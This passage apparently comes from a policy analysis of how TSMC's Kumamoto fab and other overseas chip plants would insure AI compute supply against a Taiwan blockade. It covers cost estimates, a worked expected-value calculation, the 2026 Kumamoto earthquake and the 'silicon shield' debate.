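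Some cheaper measures would do more to protect the supply of AI chips. SK hynix could store a year's supply of base dies, which are small and keep well. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* proposed a 25% American tax credit for companies that hold more than 45 days of chip inventory, and a similar credit in South Korea could cover base dies. South Korea's planned packaging plants would also help if they could attach HBM to logic dies as well as assemble it.

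### How long would installed chips last?

AI developers would still have the chips they already use, and their computing power would keep growing for a few months. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were running, because installation takes about three months. Installing the rest would increase the computing power in use by 25%.

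Leading developers could also take over chips from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million chips. Doubling that number would give them six months of growth at OpenAI's normal rate. They would have to outbid other users, including Google and Meta, which own many of the remaining chips and train their own models.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years. But companies often retire chips because better ones are available, so they would probably run them longer during a blockade. The number of chips in use should therefore shrink slowly in the first year.

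Software would keep improving too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) asked how many past advances researchers could have made under various limits on computing power, and concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Future advances may need larger experiments, though. At the growth rates assumed earlier (1.7-fold a year for computing power and threefold for software), a year with no new chips would set AI developers back by about four months. The setback would be longer if the lack of chips also slowed software progress.

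Without Taiwan's fabs, the remaining 15% of accelerator output in 2030 would expand the world's stock by about 10% in a year, compared with 70% normally. The stock normally grows that much in about ten weeks. Kumamoto would account for about ten days of that growth if its dies could be packaged. In a normal year, the Kumamoto fab helps the world reach a given level of computing power less than a day sooner.

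None of the new Japanese capacity helps if the blockade comes before late 2028, by which time AI research may already be fully automated.

### What is the insurance worth?

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would cost the world 5.3% of GDP in its first year, or about $5.9 trillion. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion. The estimates combine the damage from lost chip supply, lost trade and falling financial markets. To estimate the damage from lost chips, Bloomberg assumed that industries would cut production in proportion to the supply they lost, since a car or phone missing one essential chip cannot ship. It then used OECD data to trace the effects on suppliers in other industries.

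The two most important assumptions in Bloomberg Economics' analysis are that Taiwan has 62% of the most advanced logic capacity and that a blockade lasts a year. The 62% figure, based on 2024 data, understates Taiwan's share of AI chips, and Bloomberg Economics expects a real blockade to end much sooner. Chip inventories would run out within weeks, and idle fabs could need months to restart exports after a blockade ended. The Institute for Economics & Peace, a research organisation, estimates on its website Vision of Humanity that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output.

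The probability is much harder to estimate. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of an invasion within a decade, but that figure is a summary of opinion rather than a calculation. Bloomberg Economics considers both a full blockade and a war unlikely for now but says the risk of conflict is rising.

For a worked example, assume a 10% chance of one year-long blockade during Kumamoto's first ten years:

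- Half of the $5.9 trillion loss comes from missing advanced chips. Taiwan supplies 62% of them, so each percentage point of world supply is worth about $47 billion.
- SEMI (2025), an industry association, expects advanced capacity to grow 69% by 2028, to about 1.4 million wafers a month at 7 nm and below. Kumamoto's 10,000 wafers would be 0.7% of that, worth $34 billion in a blockade.
- TSMC would have built 80% of this capacity in Taiwan without the grant, which reduces the value to $27 billion.
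- A 10% chance of the blockade gives an expected value of $2.7 billion.

Japan has promised the fab up to $4.6 billion, so the insurance alone would be worth about 60% of the grant. It would be worth the full grant if the chance of a blockade were about 17%, or if each surviving chip were worth 70% more than assumed. The higher chip value is plausible, since buyers would use scarce chips where they were most valuable. But most of the benefit would go to other countries. In return for its grant, Japan gets only a right to good-faith talks about extra supply.

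Spreading out production also costs TSMC money. The company expects its newer foreign fabs to cut its gross margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 points later. Three points of its 2026 revenue would be about $5 billion a year, more than Japan's entire grant for the second fab.

### The Kumamoto earthquake

Critics point out that the alternative sites have their own risks. On 28 July 2026 an earthquake with an initial magnitude of 7.1 struck Kumamoto. The shaking reached 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, in two nearby municipalities and "5 upper" at TSMC's fab, according to *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto* (Chen, 2026). At "5 upper", people find it hard to stand without holding on to something.

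TSMC stopped production and confirmed the same day that the building was safe, but checking and adjusting the machines took several days. The fab was back to normal on 3 August, six days after the earthquake (Kim, 2026, *日 강진에 멈춘 TSMC 구마모토 1공장, 생산 정상화…반도체 공장 속속 재개*). Tokyo Electron restarted its nearby plant the same day, and Sony began gradually restarting its image-sensor plant on 4 August. Most stoppages in the area were for inspections (Yu, 2026, *Kumamoto quake hits electronics cluster, but impact remains concentrated in inspection-related stoppages*).

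At full capacity, six days of lost production would be roughly 10,000 wafers, or 1.6% of a year's output. A closer earthquake could do far more damage. After the Kumamoto earthquakes of April 2016, Sony took more than three months to restore full wafer production at its plant. The second fab's 3 nm machines will also need more precise adjustment than those in the first.

Earthquake risk does not disqualify Kumamoto as a backup site. A backup only has to be unlikely to fail at the same time as Taiwan's fabs, and an earthquake in Kumamoto does not make a blockade of Taiwan more likely.

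War is a stronger objection, because it could stop production in several countries at once. Bloomberg Economics assumes damage to port capacity in Japan and South Korea, and thinks China might attack nearby American bases. In its war scenario, South Korea loses 23% of GDP in the first year and Japan loses 14.7%. The Kumamoto fabs are therefore better insurance against a blockade than against a war, and fabs in Arizona would offer more protection in a war.

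### Engineers and materials

TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, and its foreign fabs rely on engineers there to solve difficult problems and on Taiwanese suppliers for some materials and parts. Bloomberg Economics allows for such dependence in its war scenario, in which lost materials and packaging, export controls and shipping problems cut advanced electronics production outside China by 75%. In its blockade scenario, production falls by 60%.

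However, running an established process takes less help than starting a new one. By 2030 Arizona should have several years of production experience, and Kumamoto is close to many of the Japanese companies that make wafers, chemicals and machines. Both sites could probably keep making existing chips for some time, perhaps at lower yields, but they would struggle to introduce a new process node or to expand the surviving 15% quickly.

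### Would moving fabs make a blockade more likely?

Many people in Taiwan believe that its chip industry protects it from attack, as Thornhill (2026) describes in *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. According to this "silicon shield" argument, China hesitates to attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and the United States has a stronger reason to defend the island because it needs them too. Fabs abroad could weaken both reasons, and this concern helps explain Taiwan's rule on keeping the newest process nodes at home.

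Dependence on Taiwan may remain high. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, but Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States impossible. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July 2026 that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

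Another reply is that chips may not protect Taiwan much. Bloomberg Economics attributes China's restraint mainly to the risk of a failed invasion, and its ambitions to politics. Other countries' heavy dependence on Taiwan's chips could even make a blockade more attractive to China, as a way to pressure many of them at once.

The effect of fabs outside Taiwan on the chance of a blockade matters more than the exact number of wafers that would survive one. If a blockade costs $5.9 trillion, raising its probability over ten years from 10% to 10.05% adds about $2.9 billion to the expected loss, enough to cancel Kumamoto's insurance value. Lowering the probability by the same amount would double that value. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability. Kumamoto, with about 2% of world capacity at 3 nm and below, is probably too small to affect Chinese or American decisions much. TSMC's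 $265 billion expansion in Arizona could affect them more, but the evidence does not show in which direction.
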